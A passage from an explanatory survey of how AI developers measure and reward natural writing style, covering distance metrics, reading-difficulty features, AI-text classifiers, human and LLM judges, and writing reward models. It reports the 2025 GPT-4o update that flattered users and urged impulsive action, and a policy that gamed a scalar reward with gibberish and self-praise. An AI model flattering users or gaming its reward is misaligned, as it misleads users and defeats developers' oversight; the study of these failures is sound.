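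Here $x$ and $x'$ are independently drawn human texts, and $y$ and $y'$ are independently drawn model texts. The first two terms are the average similarity within each collection, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. With a kernel that is 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise, the average similarity in the three-word example is 0.46 among the human choices, 0.34 among the model's and 0.31 between the two, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.46 + 0.34 - 0.62 = 0.18$. A kernel for articles would also give values between 0 and 1 to texts that are similar but not identical.

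Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can also detect repetition across responses. If a model writes nearly the same cancellation text every time, its outputs are very similar to one another, which increases the MMD. This makes distances like MMD attractive as training targets.

Samples of human writing differ from each other, so the gap between model and human text has to be judged against that variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* scores passages on grammatical dimensions, then scales the gap by how much consecutive passages by people vary. It builds on the work of the linguist Douglas Biber. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) used Biber's features to find systematic differences between human writing and text by Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

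A small distance doesn't guarantee good writing. Shuffling all the words in a collection of human articles makes them unreadable, but the word-distribution divergence from the originals is still zero. A low maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is harder to reach with unreadable text, but how much harder depends on the kernel. If the kernel compares only sentence lengths, a model could reach zero by writing nonsense in sentences of the right lengths. A model that perfectly matches a collection of dull human articles will also write dull articles.

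### Constructions that slow readers down

A reward for easy reading needs a different measure, because human writing can also be hard to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (October 2026), Thomas Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. The examples below are from the models they studied.

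| Feature | Example | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the papercut people feel" | A second subject arrives without warning |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "the worksheet hoped to teach" | The subject and verb don't fit the usual pattern |
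| Three or more nouns in a stack | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The words could group in several ways |
| Long dependency | Eight words between "guitar" and its verb, "teaches" | The reader must hold the subject in memory |
| Rare word sequence | "Every behavioral test was verified red" | The next word is hard to predict |

The last feature was measured by counting pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a reference collection, and by calculating how unpredictable the text was to a statistical model of three-word sequences. Dependency length was adjusted for sentence length because longer sentences allow longer links between words.

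The texts came from nine leading or near-leading models and five small open ones. Twelve of the models chatted with a simulated user on ten topics, nine fixed bugs in five software projects while discussing the work, and all 14 wrote school essays. The human baselines were film subtitles for the chats, text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for the coding discussions, and 2,934 highly graded student essays.

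A model's text may differ from people's simply because its content is harder to express. Clark and colleagues therefore made a second baseline by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back. The result has much the same meaning in different words, so a feature that becomes rarer probably reflects the model's style rather than its content. But translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in anyone's text, so it may cause part of any drop. The Llama models' text changed relatively little, which suggests that translation alone doesn't explain the larger drops for newer models.

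In every setting, almost all the leading models used rare word sequences more often than their own paraphrases did. The same was mostly true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". Those clauses with "that" were less common than in the paraphrases, which suggests that the models tend to leave the word out. The effects were smaller in essays, perhaps because long conversations encourage compression.

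In the essays, all nine leading models also used inanimate subjects and rare word sequences more often than the students, who were in grades 6 to 12. Adults might well use more rare word sequences than these students did. The study has no human figures for either feature in chat or coding. In chat, most of the nine models also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that".

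Among the models, Llama and the less heavily trained versions of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were closest to the students in their vocabulary and verbs. In the Olmo family, the instruction-tuned model used more rare word sequences relative to the paraphrases than the base model did, and the reasoning model used still more, resembling the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. Together with the fall in word-distribution divergence, this is good evidence that Opus 5.5's prose moved toward ordinary human usage.

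### Does training reward dense prose?

Clark and colleagues think the cause is a pressure for information density, or more content in fewer tokens. Unlike people writing for others, a model trained on verifiable rewards doesn't have to be understood. It only has to get the right answer, and limits on its context length favor brevity. For example, dropping "that" saves a token, and "bites" is shorter than "causes an issue".

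They tested part of this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The reward was

$$R = c \cdot f - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence is correct, $f$ is 1 if the format is right, $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. Each event allowed two correct wordings, and for three of the four kinds of event one was a token shorter, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The researchers used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't inflate small differences in reward.

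With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and a length penalty of $\lambda$ per token, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the short wording against the long one by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. With $\beta = 0.04$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 1.3, which moves an even split to 56% for the short wording. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is about 12 and the share is 92%.

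In the experiment, the short wording became more common as the length penalty grew. Without a KL penalty, every run with a length penalty almost always chose the short wording by the end, whereas people choose according to context. Runs without a length penalty ended up choosing it anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. The preference for the short wording also extended to optional uses of "that" that were not in the training data, as in "sure (that) the door was locked". Of four unrelated constructions tested, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the KL penalty.

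So a length penalty can change a model's grammar even if nobody asks for terse writing. It is less certain whether this explains the prose of commercial models. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task, and dropping the word "that" is very different from writing that a worksheet hoped for something. The pattern in the Olmo family fits the explanation, but its reasoning model had a different system prompt and differed from the others in more than the use of verifiable rewards.

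*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) seems to contradict the density account. It finds that model text has less varied phrasing than human text and infers that people express more ideas in the same number of words. The two findings about wording are compatible, because a model can repeat a few phrases that people hardly use. In one coding conversation, Claude Opus 5 used expressions like "verified red" four times. The inference about ideas is more doubtful, because neither study counted ideas directly and the variety of a text's phrasing doesn't determine how many ideas it contains.

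Clark and colleagues also didn't have anyone read the texts, so they measured known causes of difficulty rather than difficulty itself. A model could earn a reward for avoiding these causes and still write badly. "It is good. It is very good. You will like it." has short dependencies, common words and no stacked nouns, but tells the reader almost nothing. A model could also lower its difficulty score by leaving out the hard parts of an explanation. The measure would be more useful for comparing two texts with the same content, as the paraphrase baseline tries to do.

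### AI-text classifiers

An AI-text classifier estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text, so its "human" rating can look like a ready-made naturalness score. Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Others need no such training and use the probability a language model assigns to the wording. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, describe GPTZero, a classifier of the first kind, as relying on how predictable a text is and how much its sentences vary.

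Good classifiers are fairly accurate on ordinary articles. Graphite ran three commercial ones on 15,700 web articles published between January 2020 and November 2022, and they wrongly labelled between 1.4% and 1.8% as AI-generated. But classifiers predict who wrote a text and don't measure how natural its style is, so even a perfect one would give a high "human" score to a tax form written by a person.

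The score can even fall as quality improves. Xu and Zubiaga trained Llama-7B, a small model from 2023, with RLHF on question answering and instruction following. Its responses became more detailed and better structured, but also longer, more repetitive and easier for the classifiers to identify as machine-written. A developer who judged progress only by the "human" score would have rejected the better model. Xu and Zubiaga also found the trained classifier unreliable on short texts and on prose mixed with code, which make up much of what people ask chatbots for.

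## Who judges style, and how well

A developer who wants to reward jokes that work or paragraphs that don't drag needs a reader to judge them, because word counts and classifiers can't measure these qualities. The reader could be an ordinary user, a paid annotator, a professional writer, the specific person the model is addressing, or another language model. These readers disagree about prose, often in predictable ways, so the choice of judge partly determines which style the model learns.

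### Professional writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from American creative-writing programs, for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same assignment. The writers read pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written and the one closer to the author's style. No writer judged their own work. 516 college-educated general readers made the same comparisons. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works and repeated the comparison.

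The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

| Question | Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written | General readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style | Trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style | General readers | 51% | 80% |

The figures for prompted models are conversions from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preference look stronger than it was. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text, and with only two options this squares the preference ratio. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained writers preferred human prose by a little under three to one, rather than almost eight to one. The same conversion reproduces the percentages that the paper gives for the fine-tuned model.

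With ordinary prompting, a reward based on the trained writers' choices would push a model away from its default prose, while one based on general readers' choices would reinforce it. The trained writers, unlike general readers, also tended to reject excerpts that AI-detection software flagged. Clichés explained about 16% of that effect. Fine-tuning on an author's books removed most of the detectable habits and most of the trained writers' objections.

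The trained writers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers reached 0.41 on the quality of prompted text and the general readers reached 0.08. One general reader's choice therefore barely helps predict another's, and the group's preference for AI prose appears only in the average. The trained writers' agreement may reflect shared taste rather than better judgment, since they had similar schooling and had written the human excerpts in the pool.

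In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) used the same writing task, with 131 lay judges, and looked at the reasons readers gave. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organization, often saying that a text was "easier to follow". Expert judges discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, a stronger preference than in the larger study, but they preferred the AI text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning.

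Earlier results conflict in a similar way. According to *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), lay readers have preferred AI text even to Shakespeare, while critics ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. The paper identifies two main types of reader. One type, largely lay readers, values readability and a varied vocabulary. All this evidence concerns literary writing, and experts and lay readers may disagree less about an email. Much of the writing also came from models from 2024 or earlier.

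### Paid annotators

Professional writers are expensive judges of style. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, paid each writer $100 to rank ten sets of three texts. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, so a comparison cost about $3.30 per writer. Three writers ranked every set, and at that rate 100,000 comparisons would cost about $1 million.

A cheaper option is to train annotators. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, 11 people passed a test of writing judgment, trained for eight hours and then scored creative texts from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. This filter makes the labels more reliable but discards many of the pairs on which tastes differ.

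Crowd workers without such training do worse. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers and two LLM judges with experts who rated the same summaries. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 for every quality, while the experts' most common score varied by quality. Both LLM judges agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, the quality closest to style, both the crowd and the LLM judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The LLM judges' internal activations may contain information about fluency that their scores don't reflect, since simple models using those activations predicted the experts' fluency ratings fairly well.

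The form of the question also affects the quality of judgments and the time they take. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise choices with rubrics, which are lists of criteria to score separately. Pairwise choices reached a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for rubrics, and took less than half the time. The pattern was the same for human annotators and LLM judges.

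### LLM judges

An LLM judge costs much less than a person and can score every response during training. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. But in chat, one response is often more accurate or useful than the other, so a judge can do well even if it can't judge style.

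The Writing Quality benchmark, which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu assembled, is a harder test. It contains 4,729 judgments from five datasets. Each judgment consists of an instruction, two texts and a label for the better-written one. Experts labelled four of the datasets, and users of the voting site Arena labelled the fifth. The table shows how often three OpenAI models agreed with the labels. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

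| Dataset | Pairs | Texts compared | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | Human and AI | 7.5% | 25.8% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | Human and AI, or two AI | 56.2% | 67.4% | 85.4% |
| LAMP-test | 1,206 | AI drafts and edited versions | 37.8% | 39.8% | 41.4% |
| Style Mimic | 300 | Two human | 47.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two AI | 55.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% |
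| Average of the five | 4,729 | | 40.9% | 51.7% | 64.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46.0%, and giving GPT-4o five worked examples raised its average to 54.3%. The average counts each dataset equally, which raises o3's average because its best result is on the smallest dataset. If every pair counted equally, o3 would score about 58%.

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it chose the AI text in nearly every pair. An AI-text classifier scored 100% on the same pairs, which is possible only if the human text was always the labelled winner. The dataset therefore measures bias toward AI prose more than the ability to judge quality. In one example, an LLM judge ranked an AI passage above one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and praised the AI passage's "emotional depth".

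On edited drafts, all the LLM judges scored below 42%, so they tended to prefer the versions that experts had rejected. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use these models to improve prose. Expert and popular taste differ here too. A specialized reward model trained on professional writers' edits had the highest average on the benchmark, 74.3%, but scored only 51.0% on the Arena votes.

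Judges from 2026 are not much better on the evidence so far. *Beyond Correctness* tested 14 LLM judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, chosen so that neither text had an obvious advantage in accuracy, grammar or length. The judges averaged 53.9%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly newer judges on 526 of these pairs, and they averaged 57.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% with a simple prompt, and adding a rubric barely changed the judges' average. A judge's score on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its score on another. For example, o3 averaged 64.3% on Writing Quality but scored 48.1% on the English pairs in *Beyond Correctness*.

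Chen and colleagues also swapped the order of the two texts. GPT-5.2 reversed its preference on 46% of the creative-writing pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and Kimi K2.6 on only 11%. The accuracy figures average both orders, so a pair with reversed verdicts counts as half right. Leaving ties aside, this means that Kimi was more consistent but not more accurate, since its consistent verdicts were right about 57% of the time and DeepSeek's about 72%. A developer using DeepSeek could run each comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that flip, but would lose most of the data.

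Other recent studies find different errors:

- *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ratings of human and AI stories on 11 qualities. Human readers saw a significant difference on only two, both in favor of the AI stories, while the LLM judge strongly preferred the AI stories overall.
- In *POLARIS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Claude Opus 4.6's stories well above GPT-5.4 mini's on a rubric, 83.0 to 74.9, yet gave Opus a win rate of only 9% in pairwise comparisons.
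- Judges also differ in their biases, such as how much they favor longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a single accuracy figure can hide this.

Post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that it barely changes how much the model favors predictable stories as a judge. This is evidence against post-training as the reason judges like AI prose.

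Comparisons between LLM judges and people can also overstate how well the judges do. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with the pooled label of several people, then compare that figure with how well two individuals agree. Pooling cancels some of the individuals' quirks, which makes the pooled label easier to agree with. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrects for this on texts from software projects. On one set of contested items, three frontier models scored 0.50 to 0.56, above the 0.40 agreement between individuals but below the matched human figure of 0.57, which corrects for pooling. On the readability of code, all three fell significantly below the matched figure.

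The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these judges and may do better. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) suggests that recent models are good at telling whether a person or a model wrote a text. However, doing so doesn't require judging the text's quality.

### When users' approval becomes the reward

Ordinary users are the cheapest human judges, because they are already reading the responses. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

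The update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI's account doesn't isolate their effect.

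OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the model in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model on the strength of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. A rating given seconds after a reply records whether the user liked it, and users can like a reply that gives bad advice.

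Votes on public leaderboards have a similar weakness. Surge AI, which runs a rival leaderboard with expert writers as judges, argues that voters often spend a few seconds on a comparison and reward confident prose and polished formatting. Voters can miss mistakes such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Surge has an interest in this conclusion, but Arena's own data support part of it.

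Arena's researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does style matter?*, introduced an adjustment called style control. An ordinary leaderboard fits a Bradley-Terry model with one strength, $\beta$, for each language model. Style control adds terms for the difference in style between the two responses:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4$$

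The four values of $z$ compare the responses' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the calculation first divides the difference by the sum, so 300 tokens against 100 gives 0.5. It then rescales each feature by its typical spread across all votes. A logistic regression fits the model strengths and the style coefficients, $\gamma$, at the same time. It can separate them because the same model's responses are relatively long in some contests and short in others.

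Length had a coefficient of about 0.25, while the coefficients for the three formatting features were 0.03 or less. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a log-odds advantage of 0.41, and its responses are always one typical spread longer. Under style control, length accounts for 0.25 of that advantage, leaving 0.16, so A would win about 54% of votes at equal length. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the rankings, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell.

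The regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If longer answers win because they explain more, style control removes some of the credit they deserve. It also corrects only for the features in the formula, so a model can still gain votes through flattery or a confident tone. And it adjusts the ranking without changing the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still reward length.

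### One average reader or many individuals

The judges described so far all stand in for readers in general. *Jury Duty* (2026) observes that researchers mostly validate LLM judges against pooled human agreement without specifying which population it represents. The alternative is to model what each reader wants.

Suppose 60% of readers always prefer a terse reply and 40% always prefer a chatty one. A reward model trained on their pooled comparisons scores terse replies about 0.4 higher, which corresponds to a 60% win rate. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1 and a starting model that writes both kinds equally often, the optimal policy writes terse replies 98% of the time. Readers who prefer chatty replies almost never get one, although a model given each reader's preference could satisfy everyone.

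But the same votes could come from readers with no fixed preference, each of whom picks the terse reply 60% of the time. Modelling individuals would then gain nothing and would amount to treating random choices as taste. Low agreement, like the 0.08 among general readers, is compatible with either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask the same people to judge similar pairs repeatedly and check whether their choices stay the same.

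Averaging ratings across people also has practical advantages. One person supplies few ratings, a new user supplies none, and pooling cancels much of the noise. Averaging may also be safer, since a reward fitted to one person's approval could train a model to flatter that person.

The case for individual judgment is strongest in conversations where the right tone depends on the listener. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot and argue that no single standard of empathy fits everyone, because a reply that one user finds engaging can strike another as intrusive. They claim that annotators who rate empathetic replies to other people "inevitably drift toward reflecting their own preferences". This is plausible, but they report no measurement of the drift.

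Zhang and colleagues didn't want to rely on asking users directly, since someone who says they like enthusiasm may want calm, practical advice under stress. Instead, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer each user's personality and needs from the conversation, then write replies graded from 1 to 5. The annotator who had originally worked on that conversation checked the results. However, the model can substitute its own taste for the user's, and the annotator's check guards against this only if annotators can set aside their own taste.

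*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a personal reward model that needs only one sample of someone's writing. The model reads the sample and two candidate texts, reasons about their style and scores how closely each matches. The researchers trained it on pairs of matching and non-matching texts. The matches were other pieces by the same author or copies of the sample with a few synonyms swapped in. The non-matches were pieces by other authors, loosely related AI text and AI imitations of the author. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of this reasoning about style, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for scoring the match higher, 0 for getting the order wrong and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

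The 7-billion-parameter version picked the match about 94% of the time for authors absent from the training data, up from about 77% for the model it was built on. It reached 92% on kinds of writing it hadn't trained on, such as blogs and chat logs. Llama 3.1 70B did about equally well with only a prompt, so the gain is mainly in efficiency. The tests covered only a handful of authors.

The labels in PersRM-R1 record who wrote each text, not which text readers preferred. The reward model could therefore suit a tool that drafts emails in its user's voice. It doesn't measure how that user wants to be addressed, and someone who writes curt emails may still want patient explanations.

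### Using a different judge for evaluation

Whichever judge supplies the reward, its errors make reward hacking possible. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, therefore advises against also using the reward model as the evaluation metric, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The two roles can easily overlap, as they did in Echo-N1. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the training data for the empathy reward and supplied the reference replies that the chatbot had to beat, then scored the chatbot on tests of conversational and emotional skill.

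A different judge helps only with errors that the two judges don't share. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles, and the models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy would agree on about 60% of cases if their mistakes were independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89%, which implies that when one departed from the human label, the other did too about four times in five. In some of those cases the label may have been wrong, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The task was factual, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for style.

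Developers can use a panel of judges from different model families. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that in one study, such a panel tracked human ratings more closely than a single large judge did. But *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which measured how well several LLM judges agree on creative text, cautions that such agreement shows consistency and can't replace validation against human ratings.

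Using human judges instead of LLMs can change the results considerably. In *DSArena* (2026), people and LLM judges compared the same 500 pairs of data-science reports, and their rankings of AI systems matched only loosely. But human readers also have biases, and evaluators still have to choose between expert and general readers. A model trained to please expert writers could score worse with general readers even if the training worked as intended.

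## Reward models trained on writing preferences

Training a policy requires scoring every response it writes, which is far more than human judges could score. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict the rest, or they write criteria for an LLM judge to apply.

| Design | Input | Training target | Output | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
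| Scalar reward model | One response | Choices or scores from readers and editors | One number | The policy finds bad text that scores well |
| Generative reward model | Two responses | The same kind of choices, plus example critiques | A critique and a verdict | The verdict can depend on the order of the responses |
| Requirement-based model | A detailed prompt and one response | Responses to complete and shortened prompts | One number | Obedient but wooden prose scores well |
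| LLM judge with a rubric | One response and a list of criteria | Often none beyond the judge's earlier training | A score for each criterion | The policy exploits the wording of the criteria |
| Character pairs | A description of a character | In-character responses over default ones | No score, since the pairs train the policy directly | The policy can copy the teacher's other habits |

### Learning from editors' corrections

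WQRM (Writing Quality Reward Model) is a scalar model that had the highest average on the Writing Quality benchmark. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained it on paragraphs that language models drafted and professional writers edited, with about eight changes to each. An edit is an implicit preference, since the writer presumably thinks the new version is better. The two versions share much of their content, so a comparison between them is mostly about wording.

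Each paragraph came with quality scores from 1 to 10 for the draft and the edited version. The researchers made four training examples from each of 1,000 paragraphs. Two examples show both versions, once in each order, and the model has to pick the edited one. The other two each show one version, and the model has to predict its score. The best model was built from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It beat every version they built from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

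WQRM's 74.3% average makes it look more broadly capable than it is. It beat OpenAI's o3 on only two of the five datasets, one that pairs human text with AI text and one made of edited drafts like those in its training data. WQRM has clearly learned what editors remove from AI drafts, but there is less evidence that it can judge writing in general.

The researchers also tested whether WQRM's scores could be used to improve a text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, a model fine-tuned on the editors' changes wrote 20 revisions, and WQRM picked the one with the highest score. Nine professional writers ranked this revision, a random revision and the original draft. WQRM's pick had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The random revision ranked only slightly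 better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from WQRM's selection.

Overall, the writers' preferences matched WQRM's 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time. GRPO rescales each group's rewards to the same spread, so a policy trained with GRPO on WQRM's scores would mostly learn from noise when all the responses in a group scored within half a point of each other.

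Chakrabarty and colleagues used WQRM to pick the best of 20 revisions, not for reinforcement learning. Picking among revisions is much safer, because the result is always something the editing model would plausibly have written. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy to raise the score, so it can produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

WQRM's training data also contained no excellent prose written from scratch by people. For a later analysis, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with medians of 4.8 to 6.6 for language models working from short prompts. However, the researchers based the new scores on who wrote each paragraph, so the model may partly have learned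 to distinguish people from machines.

### Writing a critique before choosing

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a scalar reward model on about 200,000 preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They then used it with GRPO to train Qwen3-32B-Base. Most of the data was in Chinese. The policy's responses degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish, and text explaining or praising the response itself made up 22% of the average response length.

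The team's alternative was a generative reward model that reads two responses to the same prompt, writes principles for judging that task, critiques both responses, and scores each from 0 to 10. To teach the model this procedure, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet critique 1,000 pairs and kept the 500 for which it agreed with the recorded preference regardless of which response came first. Reinforcement learning then gave the model +1 for scoring the preferred response higher and −1 for scoring it lower, with a smaller reward for a correct verdict if the scores were within two points of each other. This reward depended only on the scores, so a model could earn it with a poor argument for the right choice.

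A pairwise model needs something to compare each response with. Jia and colleagues' algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), has the policy write a group of responses and picks one at random as a temporary reference. The reward model compares the responses with this reference, and each response gets the advantage

$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

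where $S_i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ are the two scores from the comparison. Suppose a response is better than three quarters of the others in its group. It will beat a random reference 75% of the time, so its average advantage is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. A response in the middle of the group averages about zero. BRPO therefore rewards a response's rank within the group, and the standard rises as the policy improves. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly every response gets the same verdict and the comparison teaches the policy little. With groups of 16, the program discards a prompt when 13 or more responses get the same verdict.

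The table compares the model trained this way, Writing-Zero, with the version trained on the scalar reward. The first column gives the accuracy of each reward model on the team's creative-writing pairs, and the other two give the scores of the resulting policies.

| Training | Reward model's accuracy | WritingBench | Team's own test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Scalar model with GRPO | 64.7% | 8.87 | 2.83 |
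| Generative model with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 57.5% | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The less accurate reward model produced the better writing model, at least on the team's own test set. Self-explanation also fell to about 4% of the average response. One possible reason is that the accuracy test used ordinary pairs of responses, while reinforcement learning also depends on how a reward model scores the unusual text that a policy may produce. A scalar model that badly overrates one such text can do a lot of damage to training, because GRPO can give a single outlier in a group of 16 an advantage of up to $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, whereas BRPO never gives more than 1. But the two versions differed in both the reward model and the algorithm, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

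The model that produced gibberish got the highest score in this comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark. It scored below Writing-Zero on Jia and colleagues' own test set, but those scores come from another scalar reward model, which the team trained on human preferences. The team reports that these scores agree closely with human ratings.

Human evaluators also compared a different pair of models, both trained from a model that had already gone through SFT. Neither collapsed into gibberish. Across 166 prompts, evaluators judged Writing-R1, the version trained with the generative reward, better than the version trained with the scalar reward on 28, the same on 120 and worse on 18. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur about 18% of the time. Writing-R1 did clearly improve on its starting model, with 47 prompts better and 13 worse. The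 main evidence for the generative reward is therefore its resistance to collapse when training starts from a base model, and there is much less evidence that it produces better prose in normal use.

### Judging stories

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward model more cleanly. Its generative model reads a story's background and two possible continuations, analyzes qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and picks one continuation.

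Professional screenwriters had labelled more than 4,000 pairs, but without giving reasons. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the missing analysis and kept it only where Gemini chose the screenwriters' favorite regardless of the order in which the two texts were shown. This left about 1,400 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The remaining pairs went into reinforcement learning, along with machine-labelled pairs on which several leading language models agreed. The machine-labelled pairs require no work from screenwriters, but they can pass on preferences that those models share and the screenwriters don't.

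On 500 new pairs, the generative model agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scalar model of the same size scored 54.1%, barely better than guessing. In Writing-Zero, the scalar model was more accurate than the generative one. The amount of data may explain the difference, because Writing-Zero's scalar model was trained on many more human-labelled pairs. A generative model can use what a language model has already learned about stories, which should help most when labels are scarce.

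Li and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter storyteller with a generative reward model, using Writing-Zero's method of comparing responses with a random reference. People preferred its stories 62.7% of the time over those of a version trained the same way but with the scalar reward model. Since only the reward model changed, this is better evidence for generative rewards than the Writing-Zero comparison. The storyteller won 59.1% of comparisons against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 25.4%. Both tests measured the overall quality of plot-driven fiction written from detailed outlines, so they don't show whether the prose sounded more natural.

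### Rankings from dropped requirements

In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) produce preference data without asking anyone which text is better. They start with a writing prompt that has several requirements about content, style, format or length. A prompt for a retirement speech, for example, might ask for plain language, 200 words, three paragraphs, a mention of the colleague's garden and a question at the end. DeepSeek-R1 answers the full prompt, then versions with one, two, three and four requirements missing. A response is less likely to use plain language if the prompt didn't ask for it, so the researchers rank the five responses from fewest missing requirements to most.

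WEval tests whether reward models can reproduce these rankings. WRL uses the rankings to train a scalar reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, treating the response to the full prompt as preferred and the response to a shortened version as rejected. The reward model receives the full prompt with both responses. It then scores a policy's responses during GRPO. By contrast, the reward model for LongWriter-Zero, an earlier system, learned to judge general qualities such as fluency and coherence.

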